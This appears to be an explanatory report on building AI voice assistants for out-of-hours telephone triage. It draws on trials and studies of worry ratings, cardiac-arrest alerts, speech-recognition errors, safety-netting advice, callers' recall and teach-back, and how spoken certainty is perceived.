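They may have been partly right. *Video triage in calls concerning children with fever* found that staff chose video over an ordinary call more often when parents were more worried. However, parents rated their worry in a questionnaire after the call, so the call may have affected their answers.

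The trial's main outcome could also have missed an improvement in triage. If the rating had led staff to see more of the seriously ill callers and correspondingly fewer of the others, the total number seen would not have changed.

### Whether an assistant should ask for the rating

*Self-rated worry is associated with hospital admission in out-of-hours telephone triage* (Gamst-Jensen, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) followed 11,338 of the patients in the trial. Within 48 hours, hospitals admitted 581 of them for at least a day. The paper gives the number of admissions for the highest worry rating, and the approximate numbers for the other ratings can be worked out from its odds ratios.

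| Worry rating | Callers | Admissions | Share admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least worried) | 1,073 | about 22 | 2% |
| 2 | 2,396 | about 38 | 2% |
| 3 | 4,088 | about 148 | 4% |
| 4 | 2,283 | about 203 | 9% |
| 5 (most worried) | 1,500 | 170 | 11% |

The odds of admission were still about three times as high at a rating of 5 as at a rating of 1 after adjustment for age, other illnesses and the reason for the call. *How parents express their worry in calls to a medical helpline* reports a similar odds ratio of 3.33 for children whose parents were very worried.

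High worry is therefore a sign of risk, but low worry offers little reassurance. Even among the least worried callers, the risk of admission was about 2%, the same as the referral threshold in the earlier example, though not every admission is an emergency. Referring everyone who gave a 4 or 5 would mean referring a third of all callers, and it would still miss about 36% of later admissions. These figures are rough, since two-thirds of callers didn't take part and the researchers didn't design the study to measure how well the rating predicts admission.

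An assistant should probably ask for the rating but use it only to be more cautious. After a 4 or 5, it could ask what worries the caller most and require a clinician to check any self-care advice. It should never dismiss a red flag or ask fewer safety questions because of a low rating. In an earlier study of 180 calls, callers volunteered more medical information when staff asked about their worry, so the follow-up question may be more useful than the rating.

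An assistant is well suited to collecting this rating. Callers can enter the number on the keypad, which avoids speech recognition errors, and a fixed rule can ensure that the software acts on it. A clinician who takes over the call could still miss the rating, as the Danish staff did, so it should appear at the top of the summary. The rating should not move callers up the queue by itself, because they would soon learn to choose 5.

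### Cardiac-arrest alerts that changed little

Another Copenhagen trial tested what happens when software detects an emergency and a human decides how to respond. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, used a model that transcribed emergency calls live and estimated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a set threshold, an alert could appear on the dispatcher's screen. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that the tool did not explain its predictions.

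The model processed 169,049 calls, including 1,110 confirmed arrests.

| | Dispatchers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Specificity | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Share of suspected arrests that were real | 55.8% | 17.8% |

The model detected more arrests than the dispatchers, but because arrests are rare, more than four in five of its alerts were false.

When the model raised an alert, the researchers randomly either showed it to the dispatcher or suppressed it. Of these calls, 654 involved a confirmed arrest and met the other criteria for analysis. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.15). Recognition took an average of 1.7 minutes in both groups, which in the group with alerts was about 20 seconds after the alert appeared. Dispatchers in that group never recognised the arrest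 in 22 calls.

The trial's design left little room for the alerts to improve recognition. It included only arrests that the model had detected, and dispatchers recognised nine in ten of those without help. The researchers had planned for a difference of 10 percentage points, but even if dispatchers had followed every alert, recognition would have risen by only 9.5 points. The results are compatible with a gain of up to about seven points, so the alerts may have helped somewhat.

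Dispatchers also had reason to doubt the alerts, since most were false and none came with an explanation. Yet obeying every alert might have been worthwhile. The researchers calculated that dispatchers would then have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each extra arrest. That is fewer than the 50 needless referrals per missed emergency in the earlier example, although an emergency ambulance costs more than an ordinary referral.

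A buyer therefore can't predict how well a model and its users will perform together from the model's accuracy alone. The operator has to measure their combined performance, and should decide in advance what each alert requires. A cardiac arrest alert could require the dispatcher to ask again whether the patient is awake and breathing normally, and to send an ambulance unless both answers are clearly yes. The service also has to be safe without the software, because downtime caused Copenhagen's model to miss a quarter of all calls.

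Iversen and colleagues also built a model that combined call transcripts with hospital records. It detected 9 of 14 strokes that operators had missed. But it was tested on past calls, and the Copenhagen trial suggests that operators might not have acted on those nine alerts. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026), a review of research on such systems, calls for prospective, real-world evaluation before routine use.

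### How speech recognition goes wrong in clinical talk

Vendors usually report speech recognition accuracy as a word error rate, which is the number of words the software replaces, drops or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. Every word has the same weight, so dropping "not" counts the same as dropping "well".

Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, asked two clinicians to judge 298 misheard patient utterances. About 40% came from real calls in which an AI agent followed up patients after cataract surgery, and the rest came from mock consultations. Word error rate poorly predicted how much a mistake changed the clinicians' understanding of the patient. For example, replacing "is" with "isn't" in "there is some extra bleeding" changes only one word but reverses the meaning.

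Background noise can make clinical notes unsafe even when it barely raises the word error rate. In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) added noise to 272 simulated consultations, transcribed them and had a language model write structured notes. Another language model judged 13.6% of the notes unsafe when no noise was added. Steady background noise raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points but nearly doubled the share of notes judged unsafe. The triage level changed much less often than the rest of the note, so a test of the triage level alone would have missed most of the errors the noise caused.

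Even without added noise, about 19% of the consultations had at least one clinically relevant negation error. Another kind of error changed "two hours" of intense pain to "two days", which could make an emergency seem less urgent.

Other people's voices can also cause transcription errors. In *The Voice on the Line*, Zolkepli (2026) ran a speech recogniser on 265 recordings with a second person talking. The word error rate was 23%, almost entirely because the software transcribed the second person's words. Filters that isolate the caller's voice can remove most of these errors, but they may also remove some of the caller's speech. Zolkepli's filter changed 5.6% of the recognised words in clean calls with only one speaker. In telephone triage, the second voice may be the patient's. If a daughter calling about her father asks him whether the pain has spread, such a filter could delete his answer.

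A phone line typically carries only frequencies from 300 to 3,400 hertz, according to *TeleASR-Amharic* (2026), a benchmark for Amharic speech recognition. Much of the difference between sounds such as "s" and "f" lies above that range. Software trained on fuller audio can perform substantially worse on speech limited to that range, so a buyer should ask for test results on real phone audio.

Impaired speech is even harder to recognize. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 systems on speech from people with dysarthria, a disorder of speech control. The best system got 13.4% of words wrong, and errors increased sharply with the severity of the disorder. Telling the models the speaker's diagnosis did not help, but further training on dysarthric speech cut one model's error rate from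 13.9% to 6.7%.

The comparison included people with conditions such as Parkinson's disease and cerebral palsy, but no stroke survivors. When someone is having a stroke, slurring may be the most important symptom in the call, and software that transcribed the words perfectly would leave it out of the record. If speech is unusually unclear, the assistant should ask whether the patient always talks like this, and treat a recent change as a red flag.

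Some transcription errors appear even when the audio is the same. Singh, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) transcribed 390 simulated or non-patient conversations for *AegisVox* and extracted 25,778 clinical facts. When they transcribed the same recordings again, a language model judged that 97% of the facts had survived intact. The other 3% is about two facts per conversation, though some of these may be the judging model's mistakes.

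Comparable figures for accents and drug names are harder to find. Ellis and colleagues give misheard medication names as an example of a dangerous error but do not report how often this happens. A buyer should ask for error rates on the accents and drug names common among the line's callers.

### How a lost "not" changes the disposition

Suppose a woman calls about her husband, who is dizzy and has dropped a cup. The assistant asks her to have him raise both arms and to tell it what happens. With the television on behind her, she answers, "He can't lift the left one properly."

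| | What she said | What the language model received |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | He can not lift the left one properly | He can lift the left one properly |
| Arm weakness | Yes | No |
| Disposition | Ambulance | Appointment the next day |

In a call where she speaks 400 words, this mistake adds a quarter of a percentage point to the word error rate. The sentence is grammatical and answers the question, so nothing in it would prompt the language model to check it. The rule that blocks self-care advice while an answer is unknown doesn't help either, because the software has recorded an answer.

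Jiang and colleagues reduced unsafe notes in heavy noise by requiring the language model to support important claims with exact quotations from the transcript. This guards against facts the model invents, but not against transcription errors such as a missing "not", because the quotation would match the faulty transcript exactly.

### Reading back, asking again and handing over

The assistant could have caught the error by reading the fact back to the woman: "I heard that he can lift both arms normally. Is that right?" If it had asked "So there's no weakness?" instead, a reply of "no" could have meant either that there was no weakness or that the assistant was wrong.

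An assistant can read details back to check what the caller told it, and use teach-back to check whether the caller has understood the advice. The evidence for teach-back is indirect. In one study from Fotland and colleagues' review, triagers in calls that led to reported medical errors listened less actively than those in other calls, and checked less often that they and the caller understood each other. The two groups of calls did not differ significantly in length, so spending longer on the phone may not help on its own. The study can't prove that more checking would have prevented the errors, and it involved human triagers.

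The assistant should read back only facts that could change the disposition, along with drug names, doses and times, because reading everything back would exhaust the caller. It should read them back one at a time, since callers tend to answer only the last of several questions asked together.

For red flags, the assistant should also ask again in other words. After the question about lifting, it could ask, "When he holds both arms out in front of him, does one drift down?" The dangerous answer to this question is "yes", so if the assistant misses a "not", both answers are much less likely to sound reassuring.

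If the software misheard 2% of such answers and its mistakes were independent, an assistant that asked twice would mishear both answers in only 0.04% of cases. But noise from a television, for example, could obscure both answers. If a first mistake raised the chance of a second to 20%, the assistant would mishear both in 0.4% of cases, still one-fifth of the error rate from asking once.

Other facts need different checks. Asking what time the pain began guards against confusing hours with days. The caller can spell a medicine's name from the packet and say what the medicine is for, which helps distinguish sound-alike drugs such as hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, and hydroxyzine, an antihistamine.

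If two answers about a red flag conflict, the assistant should act on the one that suggests danger, because the chance of an emergency is probably well above a 2% threshold. For other safety questions, it should record the answer as unknown and hand over the call after two failed attempts. If the caller and the assistant don't share a language well enough to get through the first few questions, it should bring in an interpreter or a clinician immediately.

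An assistant's failure to understand a caller is also clinical information, because the cause may be confusion, breathlessness or a stroke. The assistant should tell the clinician which answers it couldn't understand and attach the recordings. Clinicians who approve self-care advice also need recordings of the answers that ruled out danger. In the husband's case, a clinician with only the written summary would read that he could lift both arms.

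## Giving the advice and saying when to call back

A patient can get worse after the call, so a caller who stays at home needs to know what would change the advice. Triagers often leave this out, and callers forget much of what they are told.

### The parts of safety-netting advice

Roger Neighbour, a British family doctor, introduced the term "safety-netting" in 1987. *Optimising GPs' communication of advice to facilitate patients' self-care and prompt follow-up* (Friedemann Smith, Lunn and colleagues, 2022) reports that he described it as three questions for doctors to ask themselves after a preliminary diagnosis: what should happen next if the diagnosis is right, what would show that it is wrong, and what they would do then.

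The answers become safety-netting advice when a triager gives them to the caller. This advice has five parts, shown here for a caller with vomiting and stomach cramps.

| Part | Too vague | Specific enough to act on |
|---|---|---|
| What is uncertain | "It's probably nothing" | "This sounds like a stomach bug, but appendicitis can start the same way" |
| Signs to watch for | "Any change" | "Pain that moves to the lower right of your belly" |
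| By when | "If it doesn't clear up" | "If you're still vomiting at noon tomorrow" |
| Where to go | "Get some help" | "Go to the emergency department" |
| Permission to call again | "Goodbye" | "Ring us again even if nothing new has happened" |

Giving callers permission to call back matters because self-care advice can discourage people from seeking help again. Friedemann Smith and colleagues found that patients feared being seen as time-wasters if they came back with the same symptoms. In research on late cancer diagnoses, some patients felt dismissed because their doctor hadn't explained what else could be wrong or what to do if the symptom persisted.

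### What experts recommend and what trials have measured

Most of the support for safety-netting comes from professional opinion and interviews. Friedemann Smith and colleagues reviewed 95 documents, including 64 research articles. Of these articles, 36 were qualitative studies and only two were randomised trials.

The review makes 15 recommendations, which the researchers developed with a panel of six professionals and five patients. They graded inviting the patient to return as a stronger recommendation than checking that the patient has understood. But the grades reflect how well the literature explains why a practice should work, not how many patients it helped. They also found too little evidence to make specific recommendations for remote consultations.

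Better evidence may be slow to arrive because, as *Development of a tool for coding safety-netting behaviours in primary care* points out, safety-netting is now so widely recommended that a trial withholding it might be considered unethical. Researchers can still compare ways of giving the advice, and *Effectiveness of safety-netting approaches for acutely ill children* (Burvenich, Bos and colleagues, 2024) combined 30 such studies. Children whose parents received printed advice made fewer return visits than those who had usual care (odds ratio 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.87). Spoken advice, videos and websites seemed to improve parents' knowledge, while printed advice had no clear effect. The certainty of the evidence ranged from moderate to very low.

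Safety-netting is meant to bring back children who need to be seen again, so fewer return visits aren't necessarily a success. The review's main results cover antibiotics, return visits, knowledge and satisfaction, so they can't show whether seriously ill children got help sooner. The studies also took place in clinics and emergency departments, where a doctor could examine the child.

A sensible addition can have unexpected effects. In two of the studies, doctors who gave printed advice and also asked parents about their concerns prescribed more antibiotics than doctors giving usual care.

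### How much of the advice triagers give

In the Dutch study with simulated callers, triagers gave an average of 40% of the home-care and safety-netting items that the panel required. The average ranged from 26% for an adult with a fever to 56% for a nosebleed. Some triagers gave almost 90% of the items and others gave none.

Derkx and colleagues also included a case without a matching pair, a feverish five-year-old who could safely stay at home. Triagers chose the right disposition in all 51 of these calls, which would be a perfect score in a study that measured only dispositions. But they gave only 36% of the nine required items, or about three.

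Nurses at a Norwegian out-of-hours clinic did better, though by a looser standard. Hansen and Hunskaar (2011), in *Understanding of and adherence to advice after telephone counselling by nurse*, compared recordings of 100 calls with what the callers remembered. The clinic's head nurse listened to the recordings and found that, in the calls where she thought it was relevant, nurses clearly explained what to look for in 60 of 81, and in 63 of 90 they told callers they could ring back. One clear warning was enough to count, whereas the Dutch researchers checked each item on a list.

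### The same injury, typed and spoken

Software can read out a stored list of advice without missing an item, but a language model that writes its own advice can leave things out, and one test suggests it does so more often by voice. In July 2026, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Same Protector*, gave four models the same account of an injury.

In an account of about 120 words, the speaker, who is crying and swearing, describes an argument that began when someone used their perfume without asking. It turned physical, and the speaker fell down the stairs, bumping their forehead and scraping an elbow. They don't say how bad the injuries are. British guidance is to encourage anyone with concerns after a head injury to seek immediate medical advice, however mild the injury seems, so a model should direct this person to medical care.

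The researchers typed the account into each company's app, played recordings of it to the app's voice mode, and submitted it through the API, which developers use to build their own products. They collected 30 responses from each model in each condition, 360 in all, and noted whether each response directed the speaker to medical care.

| Model | Directed to care: typed | Directed to care: app's voice mode | Directed to care: API | Median words: typed | Median words: app's voice mode | Median words: API |
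|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 217 | 76 | 276 |
| Gemini | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 404 | 44 | 45 |
| GPT | 30 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 118 | 113 | 84 |
| Grok | 30 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 388 | 42 | 106 |

Every typed conversation produced a direction to get medical care, but 39 of the 120 responses in voice mode, about a third, did not.

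The shorter length of spoken responses may partly explain the omissions. In voice mode, all four models' responses that directed the speaker to care were longer than those that didn't. But Lee and colleagues argue that length can't be the whole explanation, because GPT's responses were about as long in voice mode as in text and it still left out the direction nine times.

Differences in response length weaken that comparison. GPT's nine responses without the direction had a median of 26 words, against 140 for the other 21, so mostly very short responses left it out. The researchers reply that the voice mode allowed longer answers, so the model didn't have to be brief.

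Gemini provides better evidence. All 30 of its API responses contained the direction, though they were only 25 to 54 words long. Even a very short response has room for it, since "Get that bump checked by a doctor today" is eight words.

The Gemini, GPT and Grok models behind the APIs were different versions from those in the apps. Claude's API couldn't accept audio, so the researchers gave it a transcript with measurements of the voice. Comparisons between the APIs and the apps therefore mix the effect of the channel with differences between models. Comparing typed and spoken conversations within one app reduces this problem, although GPT's app responses came from a task-oriented version of ChatGPT, which may behave differently from the ordinary one.

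The sample is also small. For 25 responses out of 30, the 95% confidence interval runs from 66% to 93%, and for 30 out of 30 it runs from 89% to 100%. Chance could barely explain the drop for Claude or Gemini alone, and it could not explain the drop for Grok. The test covered one story in one language, so it can't show how often these models would fail to direct people with other problems to care.

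The researchers scored only the first response, and a question such as "Do you need to see a doctor?" didn't count as directing the speaker to care. In a real conversation, a model might ask first and direct the speaker to care afterwards. This might excuse some of Claude's omissions, because it asked about the speaker's safety or injuries in 22 of its 30 voice responses. Grok asked in only four, so at least 16 of its responses neither directed the speaker to care nor asked about safety or injuries.

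Through the API, none of the models asked such a question in any of 120 responses. A developer who tries out a company's app and then builds on its API may therefore get an assistant that behaves differently. The researchers didn't give the models the instructions a developer would normally add, and good instructions might fix the problem. The safest approach is to store the sentence that tells the caller what to do as fixed text and have the software speak it every time.

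### What callers remember and what they do

Callers are poor judges of whether they have understood. An average of nine days after their calls, 99 of the 100 Norwegian callers said they had understood the nurse, but their memories matched the recordings less well than that suggests.

| What the nurse explained | Calls, according to the recording | Calls, according to the caller | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
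| What to look for | 60 | 68 | 73% |
| That the caller could ring back | 63 | 79 | 77% |
| Why it was safe to wait | 65 | 74 | 76% |
| Whether or when to contact the family doctor | 33 | 31 | 82% |

Some of this agreement would arise by chance, since the answer was "yes" for most callers and most recordings. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the score for what to look for was only 0.38.

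Patients forget even more when researchers ask them to repeat everything they heard. Siegrist, Mata and colleagues (2021), in *Does information structuring improve recall of discharge information?*, studied 196 patients leaving a Swiss emergency department after chest or abdominal pain. Doctors made an average of 39 statements to each patient. Patients recalled 28% of them immediately and 18% a week later. Recall of warning signs ("red flags") fell from 29% to 15%, so patients who had heard several remembered less than one on average after a week.

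Callers also overstate how closely they follow advice. In one survey that Sexton and colleagues reviewed, 49 of 51 callers said they had gone to an emergency department as advised. In three studies that checked records, only 60% to 70% had gone. The 93 Norwegian callers who said they had followed the nurse's advice probably include some who hadn't.

Callers seem more likely to follow advice when they trust the nurse and feel their questions were answered. All 74 callers who trusted the nurse said they had followed the advice, compared with 19 of the other 26. All 79 who felt the nurse had answered their questions also said so, compared with 14 of the other 21. Callers who disliked the advice may have trusted the nurse less because of it, so this doesn't prove that answering questions makes people comply. It is still a good reason for an assistant to ask whether the caller has any more questions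 before it ends the call. A quarter of callers who weren't native Norwegians said they got no relevant answers, compared with 2% of native Norwegians.

Safety-netting matters most for callers who get worse, as ten of the Norwegian callers did. Four of them rang the clinic again and five contacted their family doctor. Some may have done both, so between one and five did neither. Callers who had heard what to look for were not significantly more likely to seek help again, but 100 callers are too few to rule out a benefit.

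### Saying less, in a better order

People remember a smaller share of a long list. The American Association for Physician Leadership describes experiments in which people remembered about three of four health recommendations, but only about five of ten. They remembered more in total from the longer list, but a parent's chance of remembering one particular danger sign falls from about 75% to 50%.

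*What factors affect patients' recall of general practitioners' advice?* (Selic, Svab and colleagues, 2011) found a steeper decline among 250 patients at a Slovenian practice. A nurse tested their memory again at their next visit, on average 47 days later. The last column of the table shows how many patients would have forgotten something if each instruction had been as easy to remember as those given in pairs.

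| Instructions given | Patients | Forgot at least one | Expected if all were equally memorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 5% | 9% |
| 2 | 130 | 17% | 17% |
| 3 | 80 | 53% | 24% |
| 4 | 21 | 71% | 31% |

Patients with three or four instructions were about twice as likely to forget something as this simple calculation predicts. Doctors may have given more instructions for more complicated problems, so the number of instructions may not be the only cause. Selic and colleagues recommend giving no more than one or two instructions per consultation. That limit is a reasonable inference from how memory works, but nobody has shown that it makes patients safer, and a systematic review they cite found no trial of limiting the amount of information.

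Siegrist and colleagues tested order and structure more directly by randomly assigning groups of new doctors to training in either structured explanation or empathy. Doctors trained in structure first announced the topics, then introduced each one with a heading. Their patients immediately recalled 30% of the statements, compared with 26% in the empathy group, and reported following 39% of the recommendations within a month, compared with 27%. After a week, both groups of patients remembered equally little.

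The training may have helped most by making doctors mention red flags at all. In the structured group, 84 of 85 patients heard at least one, compared with 79 of 111 in the empathy group. An assistant can get this benefit from a fixed template.

These findings conflict with the Dutch panel's list of nine items for a feverish child. A triager who read out all nine would score 100%, but the parent would probably forget several. An assistant can give home-care advice earlier in the call, end with only what the caller must remember, and send the rest in writing.

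### Teach-back on a helpline

Evidence from the 99 Norwegian callers suggests that asking "Do you understand?" is a poor check. In teach-back, the adviser asks callers to repeat the advice in their own words and listens for what they missed. A good teach-back question makes the adviser responsible for being clear, as in "I want to make sure I explained that clearly."

*A stepped wedge cluster randomised trial of nurse-delivered Teach-Back* (Morony, Weir and colleagues, 2018) tested teach-back on an Australian pregnancy and parenting helpline. Fifteen nurses took a two-hour training session at randomly assigned times, and 637 callers answered a survey about a week after their call. Teach-back had no clear effect on the main outcome, whether callers felt they had enough information (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.37).

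The nurses' training may have helped callers who often needed help reading health material. Their odds of feeling fully confident about managing the problem were 2.44 times as high after the training, but the confidence interval ran from 1.00 to 5.98. The trial included only 127 such callers, so the size of any benefit is very uncertain.

The trial probably underestimates what teach-back can do, because trained nurses left it out of about 30% of their calls. The survey also measured how callers felt, and nobody measured what they remembered. The nurses became much more confident that callers had understood them, but callers' ratings gave little support for this.

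The trial provides less evidence about urgent calls, because Morony and colleagues excluded distressed callers and calls shorter than four minutes. The study team had listened to a sample of calls and judged these unsuitable for teach-back. The average Norwegian call lasted almost exactly four minutes. *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information* found that teach-back in emergency departments improved recall and comprehension and took less than two minutes on average, but two more minutes would make an average Norwegian call 50% longer.

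Successful teach-back also doesn't guarantee that callers will remember the advice. In the Slovenian study, every patient could repeat all the instructions within a minute of seeing the doctor, yet 32% had forgotten at least one by the next visit. Teach-back can catch misunderstandings during the call, but callers still need a reminder afterward.

### A closing for a feverish child

Suppose a father calls at nine in the evening about his five-year-old daughter, Maya, who has had a fever since morning. The assistant has asked all the required questions, and a clinician has confirmed that she can stay at home. The assistant might close the call like this, using warning signs and callback times that clinicians approved in advance.

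| Part | What the assistant says |
|---|---|
| Action | "Keep Maya at home tonight and give her small drinks often." |
| What is uncertain | "She doesn't need a doctor now, but I can't examine her, and a fever can change overnight." |
| Signs, and where to get help | "Ring 999 if any of these three things happens. She is very hard to wake. She is struggling to breathe. She gets a rash that doesn't fade when you press a glass on it." |
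| Time limit and permission | "If she still has a fever at six tomorrow evening, ring this number again. Ring sooner if she gets worse or you're worried, even if nothing new has happened." |
| Teach-back | "I want to check that I explained that clearly. What would make you ring 999 tonight?" |
| Written reminder | "I'll text you this advice now. Can you read texts on this phone?" |

The assistant gives the action first because patients tend to remember best what they hear at the start, according to research that Selic and colleagues summarise. The assistant's words take less than a minute to say at an ordinary pace. The sentence about uncertainty is short because a hedge can change how seriously callers take the rest of the advice.

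The three signs come from questions that the assistant has already asked. The Dutch panel's list for a feverish child covers behaviour, breathing and rashes, and Maya's father has just given a reassuring answer to each. If one of those answers changed, the disposition would change too. A builder can do the same for any protocol by finding the questions where a new answer would mean an emergency, then choosing the two or three signs that the caller can most easily recognise.

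The software needs a rule for judging the father's answer to the teach-back question. If he mentions waking and the rash but forgets breathing, the assistant should repeat only the missing sign and ask again. "Yes, got it" doesn't count as an answer. After two failed attempts, the assistant should ask for another adult in the house or pass the call to a clinician. Once he has named all three signs, the assistant should ask separately when he would ring back. If he adds a worry of his own, such as a very high temperature, the assistant should tell him he can ring about that too.

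The text message should use the same words as the call, so that he doesn't have to work out whether two versions mean the same thing:

> Keep Maya at home tonight and give her small drinks often. Ring 999 if she is very hard to wake, is struggling to breathe, or has a rash that doesn't fade under a glass. Ring this number if she still has a fever at 6 pm tomorrow, or sooner if she gets worse or you are worried.

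Below this, it could link to the remaining home-care advice and a short video of the glass test. Friedemann Smith and colleagues found that demonstrating the test made it clearer than spoken or written instructions alone. The message shouldn't replace the spoken advice, because the father may not open it until morning.

### Calling back automatically

Safety-netting normally relies on the caller to notice a change and ring again. Some patients would prefer the service to contact them, but Friedemann Smith and colleagues say it is unclear what effective follow-up looks like and whether electronic systems can help. Siegrist and colleagues suggest repeating the structured information later, because its benefit for memory had disappeared within a week.

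An assistant can make such calls cheaply. For Maya, it could ring at eight the next morning, ask again about waking, breathing and rashes, and repeat the time limit. It should ask about each sign separately, since a tired parent might say yes to "Is she better?" just because the child has finally fallen asleep.

Dealing with the results of automatic follow-up calls takes more resources than making the calls. In the Norwegian study, 19 of the 119 people who had been willing and able to take part didn't answer after three attempts, although they had an appointment for the interview. Ten of the 100 who did answer had got worse since their first call. At those rates, automatic calls to 1,000 people would fail to reach about 160 and find about 84 who had got worse. Calls the next morning would probably find fewer who had got worse, since the Norwegian interviews took place days later.

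The operator therefore has to decide in advance what to do when nobody answers the follow-up call. The child could be asleep, or her parents could be at the hospital with her. For most callers, it may be enough to call again and send a text message. If the first call included a worrying answer, or the caller rated their worry at 4 or 5, a clinician should try to reach them.

A promised call can also do harm if people wait for it. The assistant should tell Maya's father, "We'll ring at eight tomorrow, but don't wait for us if she gets worse." Operators should first run a trial that randomly assigns callers to receive an automatic call or not, and compares how quickly those who get worse reach care. This would be easier to justify than a trial that withheld safety-netting, because both groups would still get the usual advice.

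### Callers with no second channel

Some callers can't use a text message because they are on a landline, read poorly, or share a phone with someone who mustn't see it. In the Australian trial, 20% of callers often or always needed help reading health material, even though most had been to university. An assistant that relies on texts would give these callers the least help, although they may benefit most from teach-back.

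The assistant should ask whether the caller can receive and read a message before it decides how to close the call. If the caller can't, the assistant can cut the spoken advice to one action, the two most important warning signs and one time to call back. It can ask the caller to write these down, or to bring another adult to the phone and explain the advice to them, which also lets the assistant check that the caller has understood it (teach-back). A caller who can't write could ring a number and enter a short code to hear the advice again in the same language.

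An automatic call is more valuable for these callers because it may be their only reminder. If the line can't call them back, perhaps because they are using a borrowed phone, they must rely on memory, so a clinician should be more willing to see them in person.

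## How listeners judge certainty from words and voice

Callers judge how sure an assistant is from its words and the sound of its voice. This perceived certainty may have little to do with how often the advice is right, and the assistant is well calibrated only if the two match. A caller may follow weak advice to stay at home if the assistant sounds too sure, or ignore a correct instruction to ring 999 if it sounds too unsure.

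### What the assistant may be unsure of

Suppose the daughter whose 71-year-old father has stomach pain is talking to an assistant. It could be unsure of three different things.

| Unsure of | Example | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| What it heard | "It has spread" or "It hasn't spread", with a television on | Read the answer back, or ask again in other words |
| What is wrong | Indigestion or a heart attack | Say so briefly, then give the instruction that the risk calls for |
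| What she should do | A missing fact would decide between hospital and home | Ask for the fact, or pass the call to a clinician |

An assistant can firmly recommend an action while admitting that it is unsure of the cause. In the earlier example, a missed emergency was 50 times as bad as a needless referral, so the threshold for referral was about a 2% chance of an emergency. Count a needless referral as 1 unit of harm. If the father has a 10% chance of a heart attack, keeping him at home causes 5 units of harm on average (10% of 50), while sending him to hospital causes 0.9 (90% of 1). The assistant can therefore have no doubt that he should go, even though there is a 90% chance that he isn't having a heart attack.

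The wording should keep doubt about the cause separate from the advice on what to do. "It might be his heart, so you may want to think about an ambulance" makes the advice sound uncertain too. "I can't tell over the phone whether this is his heart. Because it could be, he needs an ambulance now" states the same doubt and uses it as the reason to act.

Assistants are less often in real doubt about what to advise than it seems. At a risk of exactly 2%, the two choices are about equally good, so it matters little which one the assistant picks. If the choice matters a lot and the assistant still can't make it, the risk estimate is probably poor because a fact is missing. Hedging then would only leave the caller to make a decision that the service couldn't.

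### What callers take "very likely" to mean

People attach very different probabilities to words used to express doubt about the cause, such as "probably" and "likely". *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how the public interprets 145 expressions of probability. Across studies, the average interpretation of "common" ranged from 34% to 71%, and that of "rare" from 7% to 21%.

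Patients' understanding of risk terms can differ greatly from the official definitions. European rules for drug labels reserve "rare" for side effects with a probability between 0.01% and 0.1%, but the average interpretation was 10%, at least 100 times the official probability. In a study of 120 people taking statins, described in *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, those who read that a side effect was "common" estimated its probability at 34.2% on average, compared with 8.1% among those given the equivalent number.

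Two callers can also interpret the same word differently. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, one person may consistently take "likely" to mean at least a 50% chance and another at least 75%, and the context can change how either of them interprets it. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, a guide for Europe's food safety authority, reports that people tend to overestimate the low probabilities such words stand for and underestimate the high ones. Showing people a table of definitions, which callers don't have, reduced the inconsistency only slightly.

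These words are especially unsuited to triage because the probabilities that matter there are small. Andreadis and colleagues found that people read "very likely" as 84% on average. A caller who reads it that way and is told that a pain is "very likely harmless" would infer a 16% chance of harm. That is eight times the referral threshold in the example, although the assistant may have meant 1%. Another caller would hear only "harmless". Ordinary language has no common words to distinguish a 1% risk from a 5% risk, although that difference may determine whether a caller should stay at home or go to hospital.

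### Numbers heard once

Patients generally want numbers. In 10 of the 12 groups whose preferences Andreadis and colleagues could compare, most people preferred numbers, either alone or with words. Many clinicians still avoid them. In one survey that Andreadis and colleagues cite, only about 35% of obstetricians and gynaecologists routinely used numbers when discussing screening tests.

The evidence that people can't retain numbers they only hear is weaker than this common objection suggests. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* describes research in which people remembered longer strings of digits when they heard them than when they saw them. The length of a message seems to matter more than whether people hear or read it. *Voicing Uncertainty* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024) summarises research in which listeners remembered more of a short paragraph than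 readers did, but readers remembered more of a long passage.

Precision also affects how well people remember a risk. In *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*, people who used the calculator recalled a whole-number risk exactly 93% of the time, but a risk with three decimal places only 43% of the time. They read the figures on a screen, so callers who only hear them might recall both kinds less well.

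An assistant can therefore give one round number, such as "about 1 in 100", but should not read out a range with its limits and exceptions. The number also needs to be based on evidence, and few services have followed up enough callers to know the risk for a particular complaint. A precise figure that the language model made up would be worse than a vague word.

### What makes a voice sound certain

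The same sentence can sound sure or doubtful depending on its delivery. Kirkland, Lameris and colleagues tested this with synthetic speech in *Where's the uh, hesitation?*. They generated eight sentences beginning "I think" with no "uh", an "uh" at the start or an "uh" in the middle, each at three speeds and three pitches. Thirty-four listeners rated the resulting 216 recordings on a scale from very hesitant to very confident.

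Speech sounded most confident without an "uh", and an "uh" in the middle of a sentence made it sound less confident than one at the start. Faster speech and a lower voice also sounded more confident, and the effects largely added up, though the "uh" had by far the strongest influence. Listeners noticed the differences in speed even though the range was modest, from 3.2 to 3.8 syllables a second.

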